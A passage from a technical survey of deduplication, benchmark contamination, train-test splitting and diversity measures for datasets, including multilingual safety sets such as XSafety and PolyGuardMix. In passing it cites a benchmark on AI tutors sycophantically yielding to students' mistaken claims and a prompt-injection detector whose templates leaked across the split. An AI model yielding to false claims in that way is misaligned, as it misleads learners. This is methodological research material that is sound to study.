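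In a separate experiment, training Olmo on duplicates of half the mysteries raised its accuracy on the other half from 66.0 percent to between 86.0 and 87.9 percent. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates gave 65.3 to 68.6 percent, so similar topics alone did not produce the gain. Some of the improvement probably came from the worked answers, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, because accuracy reached only about 82 percent with answers from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Training on semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on unseen MBPP problems by 7.2 points, but it did not help with unseen ZebraLogic puzzles.

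A common remedy is to drop the leaked items and recompute the score, but this doesn't remove these gains on unseen items. The *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* team removed 199 exact matches from an English safety test, and their filter's F1 score went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The leak may have had no effect, or it may have helped about equally on leaked and other items. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test of the same skill alongside the first. If only the first score rises, contamination is a likely explanation.

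### When few matches score high

Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Amateur to Master*, generated textbooks and exercises in five subjects, trained small Llama models on them, and tested the models on MMLU. For each of 20,685 generated samples, they found the most similar MMLU item. Their percentages work out to 25 samples with a similarity score of 0.8 or more, and they conclude that there is "little to no contamination".

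Few samples come close to repeating an MMLU question, at least by the encoder's measure of similarity. The other 20,660 may still include repeats, because Neema and colleagues don't report judging any pairs below 0.8 or running the encoder on any known duplicates.

Neema and colleagues removed only texts that scored above 0.9, a threshold that can miss duplicates. In one of their own examples, a generated exercise asks how many committees of five a club of 15 members can form, then adds a harder question about the committee's officers. The MMLU question is equivalent to the first part, so anyone who can solve the exercise can answer it. The pair scores only 0.834, so the exercise presumably stayed in the training data.

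Another pair scores 0.987. Both questions ask for the difference between classical and operant conditioning, but one uses "primary" and the other "major". An exact-match search would miss this pair. The check by Weerawardhena and colleagues might also miss it, because they discarded candidates above 0.95 on the assumption that exact matching had already caught them.

The percentages also divide matches by the number of generated samples, whereas a contamination rate should be the share of test questions with a match. In econometrics, four matches are 0.1 percent of the generated samples, but MMLU's econometrics test has only 114 questions, so those matches could affect up to 3.5 percent of it.

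An average similarity can hide near-copies. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a paper on reasoning with distracting context, reports an average similarity of 24.1 percent between its training and test questions and treats this as evidence against contamination. But the average would also be about 24 percent if 5 percent of the test questions had a near-copy scoring 0.95 and the rest scored 0.20.

### Translated test items

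String matching and fixed thresholds can both miss translations of test items. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, showed early on that such a leak can matter. They translated three English tests into seven languages, trained two models to memorise one test in one language at a time, and then tested the models in English.

| Model and test | Untrained | Trained on the English test | Trained on a translation (lowest to highest) |
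|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3 to 80.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2 to 79.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7 to 95.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 62.0 to 77.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 52.6 to 84.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 77.0 to 90.4% |

Scores rose for every language on MMLU and MathQA. Some fell on ARC Challenge, a school science test, possibly because LLaMA3-8B had translated the questions badly. European languages usually had a larger effect than Asian ones. The results come from deliberate memorisation by two older models, so they show the effects a leak can have, not its typical effects.

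Yao and colleagues also tried methods that look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour, which outsiders need when a company keeps its training data secret. One method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the test questions in their original order than in a shuffled one. It flagged one of the 42 models trained on translated tests, fewer than the two expected by chance. Another method, which checks whether a model can reproduce the answer options, detected training on the English tests but not on the translations.

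Abbas and colleagues (2026), who found that Arabic translations of MMLU questions raised English scores, trained each of their four models with 10, 50 or 100 percent of the translated test questions. A tenth of the questions raised Llama's English accuracy by 4.9 points, half as much as all of them did, which suggests that much of its gain came from practice with the format. Mistral gained only 0.3 points from a tenth of the questions, 2.3 from half and 11.3 from all of them, which looks more like memorisation.

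Methods that look for signs of memorisation in English again did poorly. One based on how confidently a model predicts the test text had an AUROC between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, worse than guessing. Abbas and colleagues then measured how often a model chose the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. For Qwen, this share rose from 9 percent with no questions leaked to 80 percent with half leaked, but fell to 49 percent when all were leaked. For Mistral, which had the largest gain in accuracy, it rose only from 24 to 31 percent. High agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but the level of agreement can't prove or rule out a leak.

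Builders who have the training data can search it for translations of the test items. They can translate the items into each language of the dataset, or use a multilingual encoder and list the nearest neighbours separately for each language, because English texts may fill a single combined list. Builders who create a dataset by translation can instead check the source documents against the tests before translating them, which is easier. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus in 36 languages, was made this way from English documents.

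It is unclear how common leaks across languages are. In the Olmo data, only 1.0 to 1.6 percent of the confirmed pairs were in different natural languages, but that range covers just two programming tests, and the embedding search may have missed translations by ranking them too low. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a review of multilingual testing, says that leakage across languages "remains poorly characterized".

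### Splitting by source item

Builders who split one pool into training and test sets can prevent many leaks without a similarity score. If each record identifies its source item, the software can put all translations, paraphrases and dialect rewrites of that item in the same set. This suits datasets such as MSAFETEMP, in which Neuwinger and colleagues made many versions of each original prompt.

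A random split almost guarantees a leak. If a source item has k versions and a share t of all records goes into the test set, the chance that a given test record has at least one other version in the training set is

1 − tᵏ⁻¹

If 20 percent of the records are randomly assigned to the test set, the chance that a test record has another version in the training set is 80 percent when there are two versions and 96 percent when there are three. It is practically 100 percent for the data in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which contains answers from 16 models to the same questions. That project used the answers to train classifiers to recognise harmful ones. To stop the classifiers from memorising questions, its developers put all answers to a question in the same split.

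The source item can also be broader than a single text. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistaken claims. Its 3,240 test cases are variants of 360 basic traps, and all variants of a trap stay on the same side of the split.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured how much a random split can inflate the accuracy of software that sorts purchases into categories. In all 24 comparisons, models trained on wording scored 0.8 to 8.6 points higher with a random split than with one that kept identical texts together. The second split could still put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so a stricter one might have lowered the scores further.

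Shared templates can cause a leak even when the source items differ. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a classifier trained to detect text that tries to override a model's instructions. The classifier was 100 percent accurate on a random split, but 70.1 percent of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. To test for new kinds of attack, builders also have to keep each template or attack type on one side of the split.

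Two source items can also be duplicates but have different identifiers, for example when two people submitted the same question. It is best to run a duplicate detector on the source items first and put matching ones in the same group. A low similarity threshold is fairly safe here because a false match only places two unrelated items on the same side of the split. But if the threshold is too low, chains of matches can join most of the dataset into one group that can't be split.

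### Checks on safety evaluations

The figures for the frequency of semantic duplicates come from programming tests, where many different problems have the same solution. These figures may not apply to red-team prompts. Published checks on safety evaluations mostly compare wording and do not estimate how many semantic duplicates the training data contain.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no runs of ten words shared between its training data and two safety tests for AI agents, ASB and AgentHarm, and correctly concludes that there is no evidence of verbatim leakage. *SafeMCP* (2026), also on agent safety, draws a stronger conclusion. It found that very few runs of 7 or 13 words in its test data also occurred in its training data, and says this confirms that there is no contamination. In *HARC* (2026), a method for making models refuse harmful requests, one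 training dataset overlapped with the attack tests in topic but shared no prompts with them. All three checks could give the same results if the training data contained a French translation of every test prompt.

The audit of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* is more revealing, though it also compared only wording. It found overlap with the training data for 21.3 percent of the prompts in the safety test Aegis-2.0, even though the developers had already tried to remove that test from it. It also found overlap for 27.1 percent of a Russian set of prompt injections, but for only 0.07 percent of an English translation of the same set. The developers knew that this low figure did not prove the English set was independent of the training data, because the items came from a repository they had also used for training data. Comparing source identifiers would have found the link in both languages.

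Stricter cleaning removed too much data. An early rule based on runs of four characters removed 92 to 96 percent of the candidate training texts. A later rule for near-matches removed too many harmless Russian prompts on the same topics as harmful ones. The developers replaced the early rule, and for most of the data they deleted only exact copies and marked near-matches for review.

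## Choosing clusters and diversity measures

A dataset without duplicates can still be narrow. To show that a dataset is broad, its builders sort the prompts into topics and count the topics, or they compute a diversity measure, which is a formula that turns a set of embeddings into one number. Both methods usually rely on the same kind of similarity scores as deduplication, so they can make the same errors.

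### Variety, balance and disparity

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) uses a scheme that Andy Stirling published in 2007 to separate three properties of a dataset. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

The phrase "covers 40 topics" is a claim about variety only. Suppose half the prompts belong to one topic and the other 39 topics share the rest equally. One common way to take balance into account is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, where p is the share of prompts in each topic:

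effective number of topics = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The result is 40 for 40 equal topics and 12.5 for the lopsided dataset. Neither figure reflects disparity, because neither would change if all 40 topics were branches of tenancy law.

Whether variety or balance matters more depends on how the dataset is used. A red-team dataset needs variety to expose failures on rare kinds of harm, while balance matters more for reporting a single average failure rate.

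### How clustering settings determine the topic count

If prompts have no topic labels, builders usually cluster the prompts' embeddings and treat each cluster as a topic. With k-means, which SemDeDup also uses, the builder sets the number of clusters in advance, regardless of how many subjects the prompts cover. A reported count of 400 topics may therefore be only the number the builder chose.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a topic hierarchy for a public preference dataset of about 140,000 prompts. The prompts come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. GPT-5 mini wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic and task, an encoder turned the descriptions into embeddings, and k-means clustered them. Jung and colleagues tried 100 to 600 clusters. More clusters made the topics more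 specific but left fewer votes in each, which made it harder to tell models apart, so they chose 400 as a compromise.

GPT-5.2 then arranged the 400 clusters under broader headings. The researchers instructed it to create 6 to 10 top-level categories, with an average of five mid-level categories in each. They added 10 percent of the higher-level categories by hand and moved 13 percent of the clusters. The finished hierarchy has 8 top-level categories, 53 mid-level categories and 400 clusters, so a builder could truthfully report any of these numbers as the topic count.

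The topic shares are more informative. Prompts about programming and AI make up about 30 percent of the dataset, which probably reflects who uses the site. More than 1,000 prompts are simple greetings, and the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" occurs 205 times with small changes in wording. An average cluster has about 340 prompts, so one repeated question can fill most of a cluster. Jung and colleagues found that such repeats sometimes formed their own cluster. A missed duplicate can therefore raise the number of topics as well as the number of unique prompts.

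Some conclusions depend less on k. The researchers reran the procedure twice for each value of k and checked which prompts fell into categories whose model rankings were most or least like the overall ranking. The runs agreed on 86 percent of prompts.

### Density-based clustering and noise

Density-based clustering doesn't require the builder to choose the number of topics. HDBSCAN, the version most often used for text, finds regions where many embeddings lie close together, separated by emptier regions. The builder sets a minimum cluster size, and the algorithm labels any text outside a large enough dense region as noise.

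The minimum cluster size also limits the number of topics. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models with human and simulated users, clustered opening prompts at two settings. A cluster had to contain at least 1 percent of the prompts at the coarse setting and 0.5 percent at the finer one, with a minimum of 10 prompts at both. These settings allow at most 100 and 200 topics, respectively. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts, a kind of harm with 80 prompts could form a topic only at the finer setting.

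The share of noise is often large. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a preference dataset in which HDBSCAN left 32 percent of prompts without a cluster, so the list of topics covers only about two thirds of the prompts. The rest may include the most unusual requests in the dataset, which should matter most to a builder who wants broad coverage.

Builders can leave out prompts that the clustering algorithm labels as noise, count them separately or force them into clusters. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines a social network whose users are all AI agents. HDBSCAN labelled 39.7 percent of comments and 49.9 percent of posts as noise, and the researchers then assigned each to the topic with the nearest centre. This changes the relative sizes of the topics without adding any, and a reader who sees only the final topics can't tell that about half the posts fitted none of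 them well. Another option is soft clustering, which gives each text a probability for every topic. *Structural invariants and semantic fingerprints in the "ego network" of words* (2022) tried it on tweets because HDBSCAN left many without a topic even at its most lenient settings.

Merging topics afterwards changes the count again. The study of AI agents merged 3,142 comment topics into 48 broader ones, and 793 post topics into 9. The researchers chose the best-scoring number of broader topics between 5 and 50. Since 48 is close to the upper limit, a wider search might have produced more comment topics.

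### When one topic becomes two because of language

Clustering can also count the same topic once per language. In *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) clustered 163,150 pairs of English and Chinese thesis abstracts. Every subject occurs in both languages, so a good method should group the two versions together. With a multilingual encoder and default settings, the popular topic-modeling software BERTopic produced separate English and Chinese topics about cells and proteins, and did the same for finance.

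This happened because some of the numbers in each embedding mainly reflected the language of the text. UMAP, which shortens embeddings while trying to keep close neighbours together, made the difference larger. Many pipelines, including BERTopic, run UMAP before clustering. If a clustering into 50 topics separates two languages completely and evenly, the dataset may have only 25 subjects.

Chang and colleagues replaced UMAP with singular value decomposition, which concentrates most of the embeddings' language information in a few dimensions. They then either put all dimensions on the same scale or deleted the one that differed most between the languages. To test the topics, they measured whether each topic's English and Chinese keywords occurred in matching documents, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rose from −0.202 with UMAP to 0.171 with rescaling and 0.179 with deletion. The gains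 were small or absent with mBERT, an early multilingual model. Newer encoders may have less of this problem, but builders can check for it by listing the share of each language in every cluster.

The English descriptions in the Arena hierarchy are another way around it, but like translation before deduplication, they hide a prompt's dialect.

### The silhouette score and six harm categories

The silhouette score is a common measure of how well separated clusters are. For each text, a is its average distance to the other texts in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster:

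silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A text with a = 0.30 and b = 0.50 scores 0.40. Scores near 1 mean a text is much closer to its own cluster, scores near 0 mean it lies on the border between clusters, and negative scores suggest it is in the wrong cluster. A dataset's score is the average of its texts' scores.

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) clusters prompts from five safety datasets into six harm categories. It reports a silhouette score of 0.472 and describes the separation as clear. When a text is closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette score is 1 minus the ratio of the first distance to the second, so a typical text was roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the next one.

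The researchers calculated that score after using UMAP to reduce each embedding to two numbers. It would probably be lower on the full embeddings. They also chose the encoder, the UMAP settings and the distance measure by comparing silhouette scores and running times, so their procedure tends to find well-separated clusters.

The silhouette score was highest at six clusters, at 0.455 in that comparison, while the elbow method, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the spread within clusters by much, suggested five. Bennion and colleagues chose six partly because an existing list of harms led them to expect more categories. Two of the five datasets, BeaverTails and AILuminate, use lists of 14 and 12 categories, so the clustering doesn't show that the datasets cover only six kinds of harm. To name the clusters, they gave GPT-4 four prompts from each and had it pick a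 name from an existing list.

The differences between datasets are more useful. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated on privacy, and those in WildGuardMix on self-harm. Even these differences may partly reflect format, because an encoder may place long scenarios apart from short questions regardless of the harm involved. Median prompt length is above 700 characters in both datasets, and between 55 and 136 in the other three.

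A high silhouette score can also result from the errors described earlier. Many copies of one prompt form a tight cluster, in which the average distance between prompts is close to zero. Clusters that separate languages instead of topics can also score well. Reading prompts from the middle and edge of each cluster is a better way to check whether the cluster is a topic.

### Mean pairwise distance and the Vendi Score

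Diversity measures can avoid clustering altogether. The most widely used one is the average distance between all pairs of texts:

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here n is the number of texts, and the sum runs over every pair once. This average can be higher for a dataset with duplicates than for one without. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two ways of placing 16 points in a square. With four identical points in each corner, the mean distance is 0.91, the highest possible. With 16 different points spread over the square, it is 0.71. By this measure, four very different prompts repeated four times each could look more diverse than 16 different prompts.

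Friedman and Dieng proposed an alternative in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts from a table K with the similarity of every pair of texts and ones on the diagonal. After dividing K by n, the software computes its eigenvalues λ, which describe how the variation in the texts is divided among independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can take the place of the topic shares in the entropy formula:

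Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of 0, so it acts as an effective number of different texts. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. With s = 0.92 they are 0.96 and 0.04, and the score is

exp(−0.96 ln 0.96 − 0.04 ln 0.04) = exp(0.168) ≈ 1.18

The table gives the results for three of the average similarities that Yang found with EmbeddingGemma.

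| Second text | Similarity | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect version | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Most distant translation | 0.534 | 0.466 | 1.72 |
| Unrelated document | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.83 |

The dialect version adds 0.18 to the Vendi Score of a single text. The distant translation adds 0.72, which is 86 percent of what an unrelated document adds. Neither should add anything if the score is meant to count distinct requests, but the dialect version should add more than 0.18 if the score is meant to measure language coverage. The Vendi Score has no threshold, but the detector's errors still change it by fractional amounts.

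The effect is similar in a slightly larger set. Two unrelated texts score 1.83. Adding a distant translation of each raises the score to 3.07, if every pair other than a text and its own translation has a similarity of 0.41. Four unrelated texts would score 3.23.

The Vendi Score also depends on how similar the encoder rates unrelated texts. If every pair among 100 texts has a similarity of 0.41, the score is about 29. If the similarity is 0.10, it is about 85. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable, and "effective number" doesn't mean number of topics. Similarities can be rescaled for each language pair when setting thresholds, but this may not work for the Vendi Score because the rescaled matrix can have negative eigenvalues, for which the formula is undefined.

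Repeating a text can lower the Vendi Score because it makes the set less balanced. Two texts with a similarity of 0 have a score of 2.00, and adding an exact copy of one of them lowers the score to 1.89.

### What a good measure should do

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity measure when comparing sets of a fixed size. The measure should rise whenever distances between texts grow (monotonicity). It should also rise when any non-duplicate text replaces a duplicate (uniqueness). Small changes in distance should not make it jump (continuity). None of the existing measures they examined met all three requirements.

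The Vendi Score is not monotonic, so it can fall when points move further apart. In one example, three points lie on a circle, and moving one of them further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the points have a negative cosine similarity, which may be rare with an encoder that gives unrelated texts an average similarity of 0.41, so the example doesn't show how often the problem occurs with prompts.

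Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that meet all three requirements, but computing them takes far too long for real datasets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since introduced another measure and proved that it meets the requirements when the texts are points in Euclidean space. Adding an exact copy of a text doesn't change this measure's value. But such a proof takes the distances as given, so if an encoder places a translation far from its original, even a measure that meets all three requirements will count the translation as new content.

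### EmbDivBench

EmbDivBench, a benchmark that Su, Wegmann and colleagues built, tests whether measures respond to known changes in a dataset. It covers 21 measures. Each test uses five datasets of 10,000 items that differ in only one property:

- For variety, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50.
- For balance, 50 categories range from equal sizes to one category with half the items.
- For disparity, 50 categories come from between 10 and 50 broader fields.

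One version of the benchmark uses artificial points with a known structure. The other uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as the categories. The researchers repeated every test five times and calculated the rank correlation between each measure's values and the true order, where 1 means the measure ordered all five datasets correctly.

The table shows the measure from each of four families that did best on Wikipedia text. The figures are averages over the three properties.

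| Measure | What it computes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread | 0.88 |
| Cluster Inertia | squared distances from texts to the centres of their k-means clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer Distance | average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi Score | effective number of different texts | 0.77 |

Mean pairwise distance did poorly. Its average correlation on Wikipedia text was about half that on the artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

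No measure met the threshold for isolating a single property, which was a correlation of at least 0.9 with that property and within 0.2 of zero with the other two. A higher score can therefore mean more topics, a more even spread across topics or more distance between topics, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Disparity was the hardest property to measure. On Wikipedia text, Graph Entropy had a correlation of 0.80 with disparity using the all-MiniLM-L6-v2 encoder but 0.50 using a larger Qwen encoder. Its average correlation over three encoders was 0.61. MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest set of links that joins all the texts, reached 0.70.

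The benchmark provides little evidence about multilingual prompts because its natural text consists of single English sentences. About 18 percent of the sentences in a checked sample didn't fit their assigned topic. The benchmark also doesn't test whether dialects, translations, or opposite requests in similar words make a measure give misleading results.

A diversity measure can also rank datasets correctly without measuring their coverage. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for computing such measures, applied three of them to mixtures of 1,000 text excerpts from different sources.

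| Sources | Graph Entropy | Vendi Score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6898.4 | 90.10 | 0.812 |
| News, research abstracts | 6897.5 | 137.60 | 0.917 |
| News, research abstracts, GitHub | 6900.9 | 178.77 | 0.941 |
| News, research abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 6902.2 | 202.67 | 0.952 |

Across the four mixtures, the Vendi Score more than doubled, while Graph Entropy changed by less than 0.1 percent and fell slightly when research abstracts were added to the news excerpts. Graph Entropy changed so little because of how it is calculated. The software divides each text's distance to every other text by the sum of those distances, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the entropies of all the texts. The maximum total is n ln(n − 1), or about 6,907 for 1,000 texts, and the score for the news excerpts alone was already within 0.2 percent of it.

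Dividing by the sum also removes the overall scale. A set in which every pair of texts is 0.05 apart gets the same maximum score as one in which every pair is 0.60 apart. A thousand evenly spaced paraphrases of one request could therefore score as high as a thousand unrelated requests. Graph Entropy may still work well for ranking sets that differ in topic structure, but its value can't support a claim about how much a dataset covers.

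Scores from before and after deduplication are also hard to compare. Graph Entropy and MST Dispersion are sums, so they tend to fall when the software removes texts, whatever those texts contain. Builders can avoid this by comparing random samples of equal size. Chamfer Distance, by contrast, rises partly because of the deduplication threshold. If a detector compares every pair and leaves none with a similarity above 0.90, each remaining text is at least 0.10 from its nearest neighbour. This raises the score even if the deletions removed dialect versions that the builder wanted to keep.

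The encoder also determines what kind of diversity a score describes. *emb-diversity* compares about 800 essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. An encoder for meaning gave Vendi Scores of 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the model essays, while an encoder for writing style gave 3.3 and 1.57. Builders can measure the range of languages in a dataset by using lists of grammatical features instead of text embeddings. A set of Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German scored 1.3 this way, and a set of Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba scored 2.4.

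### Adding near-duplicates on purpose

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, tested their own measure on a dataset that they made more redundant step by step. PLDiv uses the same shortest set of links as MST Dispersion, but squares the length w of each link:

PLDiv = ¼ Σ w²

An exact copy adds a link of length 0 and leaves the score unchanged. Squaring the lengths gives long links more weight, so isolated texts or groups of texts add more to the score.

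The test started with 400 instructions from Dolly-15K, a set of instructions and answers for training language models. The researchers then replaced a growing share with the nearest neighbours of those they kept, always within the same type of task and keeping the total at 400.

| Share replaced | PLDiv |
|---|---|
| 0% | 115.5 |
| 10% | 112.2 |
| 25% | 107.9 |
| 50% | 99.7 |
| 75% | 92.7 |

PLDiv fell at every step and had a higher correlation with the share of original instructions than the other measures tested, including the Vendi Score. But it had dropped only 20 percent when three quarters of the instructions were replacements. A builder who saw a score of 92.7 without the starting value could not tell how redundant the dataset was.

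The replacements were also not near-duplicates in the usual sense. Their average similarity to the instructions they were meant to duplicate was about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random pairs of the same type. Many were probably different requests on a related subject, and if so, PLDiv should drop only modestly. The experiment is weaker evidence that PLDiv detects repeated prompts than that it falls when a dataset becomes narrower.

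Exact copies caused a problem for PLDiv in another test, where people had rated the diversity of sets of ten story endings. Of the 203 sets, 118 contained an exact copy, and the ratings closely followed the number of unique endings. Across all 203 sets, PLDiv matched the ratings less well than other measures did. Among the 85 sets without copies, it correlated best with the ratings for all five encoders, though usually by a small margin. Builders who use PLDiv therefore need to report the number of exact copies separately.

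Squaring the distances reduces the effect of translations but doesn't remove it. With cosine distance and the similarities from the Vendi example, a link to a dialect version adds 0.0016 to PLDiv, a link to the distant translation adds 0.054, and a link to an unrelated document adds 0.087. The distant translation still adds 62 percent as much as an unrelated document.

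## Calculating what the errors do to reported coverage

How much a detector's errors change a diversity measure depends on every similarity score in the dataset, but a short formula is enough to calculate their effect on a plain count of unique items.

### The reported count for one language slice

Suppose a language slice has N items, of which D are distinct. The other N − D are redundant, because each repeats one of the distinct items. False merges delete a share f of the distinct items, which leaves D(1 − f). The detector also catches a share r of the redundant items and misses the rest, which leaves another (N − D)(1 − r). The builder reports the sum:

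reported count = D(1 − f) + (N − D)(1 − r)

Here is an invented dataset with an English slice and a Swahili slice:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Items (N) | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Distinct items (D) | 5,000 | 900 |
| Distinct items wrongly removed (f) | 2% | 20% |
| Redundant items caught (r) | 90% | 60% |
| Distinct items left | 4,900 | 720 |
| Redundant items left | 100 | 40 |
| Reported count | 5,000 | 760 |

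The English count is correct because the detector deletes 100 distinct items and misses 100 repeats. The Swahili count is 140 too low. Swahili's share of the distinct items is 900 out of 5,900, or 15.3 percent, but its reported share is 760 out of 5,760, or 13.2 percent. The total is only 2.4 percent too low, so someone who checked only the total would probably accept it.

In English, 100 of the 1,000 deleted items (10%) were distinct and should have been kept, compared with 180 of 240 (75%) in Swahili.

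Removal rates are misleading too. The Swahili data were less repetitive than the English data, with 10 percent of items redundant compared with 17 percent, but the software removed 24 percent of the Swahili items and 17 percent of the English ones. Published removal rates also mix real repeats with errors. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in 3.04 percent of C4 and 13.63 percent of RealNews, a collection of news articles. Newspapers do reprint each other's stories, but we can't tell from the rates alone how much of the difference is real.

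### How the amount of repetition changes the error

The same detector can make one dataset look too narrow and another too broad. The table applies the English error rates, f = 0.02 and r = 0.9, to three sets of 10,000 items.

| Distinct items | Reported count | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 8,920 | −0.9% |
| 5,000 | 5,400 | +8% |
| 1,000 | 1,880 | +88% |

When a dataset has few repeats, false merges matter most and the count of distinct items is usually too low. When most items are repeats, even a detector that catches 90 percent of them misses enough to nearly double the count. A correction calculated for one dataset therefore doesn't apply to another, even with the same encoder and threshold.

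Translated datasets are an extreme case when the builder is counting requests, because nearly every item repeats another.

### XSafety and PolyGuardMix

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, a safety test with 28,000 queries. Each of its ten languages has 2,800 queries, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. The queries for 13 of the issues come from a Chinese benchmark, and those for the other issue come from an English one. Google Translate translated the queries into the other languages, and professional translators corrected the results.

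Take a hypothetical detector that makes no false merges. It links 70 percent of the translations to their source and leaves the rest as single items. It then reports

2,800 + 25,200 × 0.30 = 10,360

distinct requests, 3.7 times the real number. For language coverage, the right answer is 28,000 and the same 10,360 is 63 percent too low.

The true number of requests may be somewhat above 2,800, because the translators also adapted queries whose harm did not carry over to another culture. Wang and colleagues give no separate figure for these changes. The translators modified 15.5 percent of the text in a first round of proofreading and 3.4 percent in a second, but those figures include ordinary corrections.

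The 70 percent is an average, and an encoder will probably link some languages better than others. Suppose the detector links 90 percent of the French translations and 30 percent of the Bengali ones, and always keeps the source. It leaves 280 French queries and 1,960 Bengali ones, so Bengali appears to have seven times as many unique requests, although both slices contain the same 2,800. Missed duplicates outnumber false merges here, so poor performance makes a language look larger, whereas it made one look smaller in the Swahili example.

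*FineWeb2* (2025) and *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describe web-text pipelines that deduplicate each language separately and never compare texts across languages. Such a pipeline would report all 28,000 XSafety queries as unique if it made no errors within a language. *LinguaSafe* (2025) lists XSafety's size as 28k in a table comparing multilingual safety datasets. The table also has columns for translated and native data, which readers need to interpret the sizes.

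PolyGuardMix, a dataset for training filters that detect harmful prompts and answers, is much larger. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots, and the other 1.47 million are machine translations from an English dataset. *WildGuard* (2024) puts the training part of that English dataset at 86,759 items. Since 17 × 86,759 is about 1.47 million, the translated portion seems to contain each item once per language, including English.

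PolyGuardMix therefore has at most about 517,000 distinct items, or 27 percent of the number of samples. If a detector caught 70 percent of the translations and made no false merges, the reported count would be about 933,000, or 1.8 times the real number. There may be fewer distinct requests than distinct items, because 37,976 of the English items pair a prompt with a response, and several of these may share a prompt.

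Repetition also changes which topics seem most common. The translated portion makes up 77 percent of the samples but only about 17 percent of the distinct items. The most common kinds of harm in it are non-violent crimes and hate, while sex crimes and sexual content are most common in the real conversations. A topic chart that counts samples will therefore mostly reflect the translated English dataset.

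More samples did not always make PolyGuardMix more useful for training. Kumar and colleagues trained models separately on its 0.43 million real samples and its 1.47 million translated ones, then tested them on two groups of outside benchmarks. For the two larger models, the real samples gave slightly better average results on one group and clearly better results on the other. For the smallest model, the translated samples did better on both. This is only weak evidence that translations add less than their number suggests, because the outside benchmarks resemble the real conversations more closely and each result comes from a single run.

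Some methods need the translations. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, train a model to respond to a harmful query in Bengali as it would if it also saw the English version. Merging the two versions would destroy the pair the method needs. Their notation treats a query and all its translations as one sample, so the number of samples is also the number of requests.

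### How false links chain together

The calculation so far treats f as a fixed number, but in practice f depends on the size of the dataset and on how the software turns matching pairs into groups.

Many pipelines treat every connected set of texts as one group of duplicates, as Lee and colleagues did. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual pipeline that does this and keeps one document per group. But a chain of near-duplicates can connect very different items. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) gives the example of a series of pictures in which a cat gradually turns into a dog, with each picture a near-duplicate of the next.

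A dataset of 10,000 prompts contains

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 ≈ 50 million

pairs. Suppose all the prompts are distinct, and the detector wrongly links one random pair in 100,000. That produces about 500 false links. Most of them join two prompts that were still in separate groups, so the number of groups falls to about 9,500 and f is 5 percent.

If the error rate rises to one pair in 10,000, there are about 5,000 false links, and each prompt has one on average. A giant cluster starts to form at this point, according to a result on random networks by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. Above that rate, chains of links join a large part of the dataset into a single group.

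| Random false links per 100,000 pairs | Average links per prompt | Groups | Largest group | Prompts kept by SemDeDup's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9,500 | a handful of prompts | 9,520 |
| 10 | 1 | 5,000 | a few hundred | 6,320 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,620 | about 7,970 | 4,320 |

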